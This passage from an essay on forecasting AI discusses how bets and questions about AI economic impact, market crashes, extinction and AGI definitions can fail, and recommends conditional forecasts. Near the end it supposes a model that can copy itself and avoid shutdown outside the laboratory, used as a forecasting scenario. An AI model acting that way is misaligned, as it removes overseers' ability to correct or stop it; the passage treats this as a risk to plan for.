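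### What precise questions miss

Moll and MacAskill's rules depend on official statistics, which might leave out something important. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that takes the opposite approach. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse, so he wins $5,000 if world output either reaches at least four times its 2024 level or falls to half that level or less by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan, an economist who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years requires growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in six.

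Caplan will judge the bet himself, based on what output "conceptually" was rather than on the official figures. If autonomous AI systems were building huge amounts of machinery in space that no government counted, he would try to count it. This protects the bet from a bad statistic but makes it depend entirely on Caplan's honesty and judgement. Using an official series would remove that dependence but could miss real output, and no rule avoids both problems.

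Another bet shows how easily a precise condition can fail to capture what it is meant to measure. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres falling below $8.5 billion. This definition leaves out share prices, so investors could lose most of their money while all three companies kept growing, and that would not count as a crash. Remmelt and Marcus admit that good criteria were hard to find.

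Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the optimist pays the pessimist in advance and gets the money back, with more on top, if the world survives. In Caplan's 2017 bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. This condition leaves little room for argument, but Caplan would technically win even if AI killed 99% of humanity.

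The term AGI is even harder to define. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five kinds of definition to check the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The evidence came from systems from 2024 and 2025, so the results may differ for today's models.

| What the definition requires | Is it AGI? |
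|---|---|
| Better results than people on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Replacing people in paid work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| A high enough level on a scale of skill and breadth | No, only "emerging" AGI |
| Matching an educated adult across all the main mental abilities | No, because of weaknesses such as poor long-term memory |
| Learning unfamiliar kinds of task efficiently | No, since the best competition entry solved only 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

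Tests of the same generation of systems therefore support both "AGI has arrived" and "AGI has not arrived". A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 can't be checked until the forecaster says which test the system must pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also found that better definitions won't end the disagreement, because people who share a definition, a workplace and the same data still reach very different conclusions.

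### Groups of questions, definitions and conditions

Any one question can fail to measure what it is meant to, so it is safer to ask several that would fail in different ways. For the misreported survey, titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely each scenario is. The institute could then ask each expert which scenario the panel will choose most often, and how many panellists will agree with the expert if progress really is rapid. Only the last two answers can be scored objectively, but the first shows what the expert believes.

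deBoer had the right idea in using 17 measures. His mistake was to combine them into a single verdict, so that one shrunken occupation could outweigh 16 signs of a normal economy. Scored separately, as Manifold's traders priced them, they would show *where* the economy had changed. Something close to Alexander's own question on Manifold should be among them. Alexander asks whether by 2028 there will be a visible break in American growth, unemployment or productivity that most economists attribute directly to AI. Traders put the chance at 42% in June 2026. Although "visible" and "most economists" leave some room for argument, the question is about AI's effect, and a pandemic would not settle it by accident.

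For claims about AGI, Aguilera Briones proposes examining the definition before anyone argues about whether a system meets it. The method rates a definition on five criteria:

- whether someone could carry out the test
- how broad a range of abilities it covers
- whether it makes clear if the AI must act on its own
- which people it uses for comparison
- whether its owners can change the test later without a fixed procedure

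A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who would profit from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the rules. No definition got top marks on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and calls for independent tests, so the ratings deserve little weight. The audit is still worth copying, especially in contracts and laws, where a company might otherwise write the test that determines its own obligations. Separate labels such as AGI-1 and AGI-2 are enough in an ordinary argument.

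Claims about leverage need conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether their decisions would change that chance. They recommend asking how a forecast would differ under different policies. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if governments license the most powerful models, and again if they don't. Only one of these conditions will come true, so only one forecast can be scored.

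The two numbers can also mislead officials, even if both are accurate. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or fairly safe. Without licences, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI is dangerous and 2% if it is safe, and licensing halves the chance in each case. But governments are more likely to require licences when they see danger, so they require them 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 9% in futures with licences and about 5% in futures without them. An official who compared the two figures would conclude that licensing makes catastrophe more likely, although it cuts the risk in half.

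A better question keeps the danger the same and varies only the policy. The forecaster could assume that evaluators have found a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory, then estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without government licensing in response. If a policy is small enough to try out, like the hospital audits, a funder can choose at random who gets it and measure the difference in outcomes.
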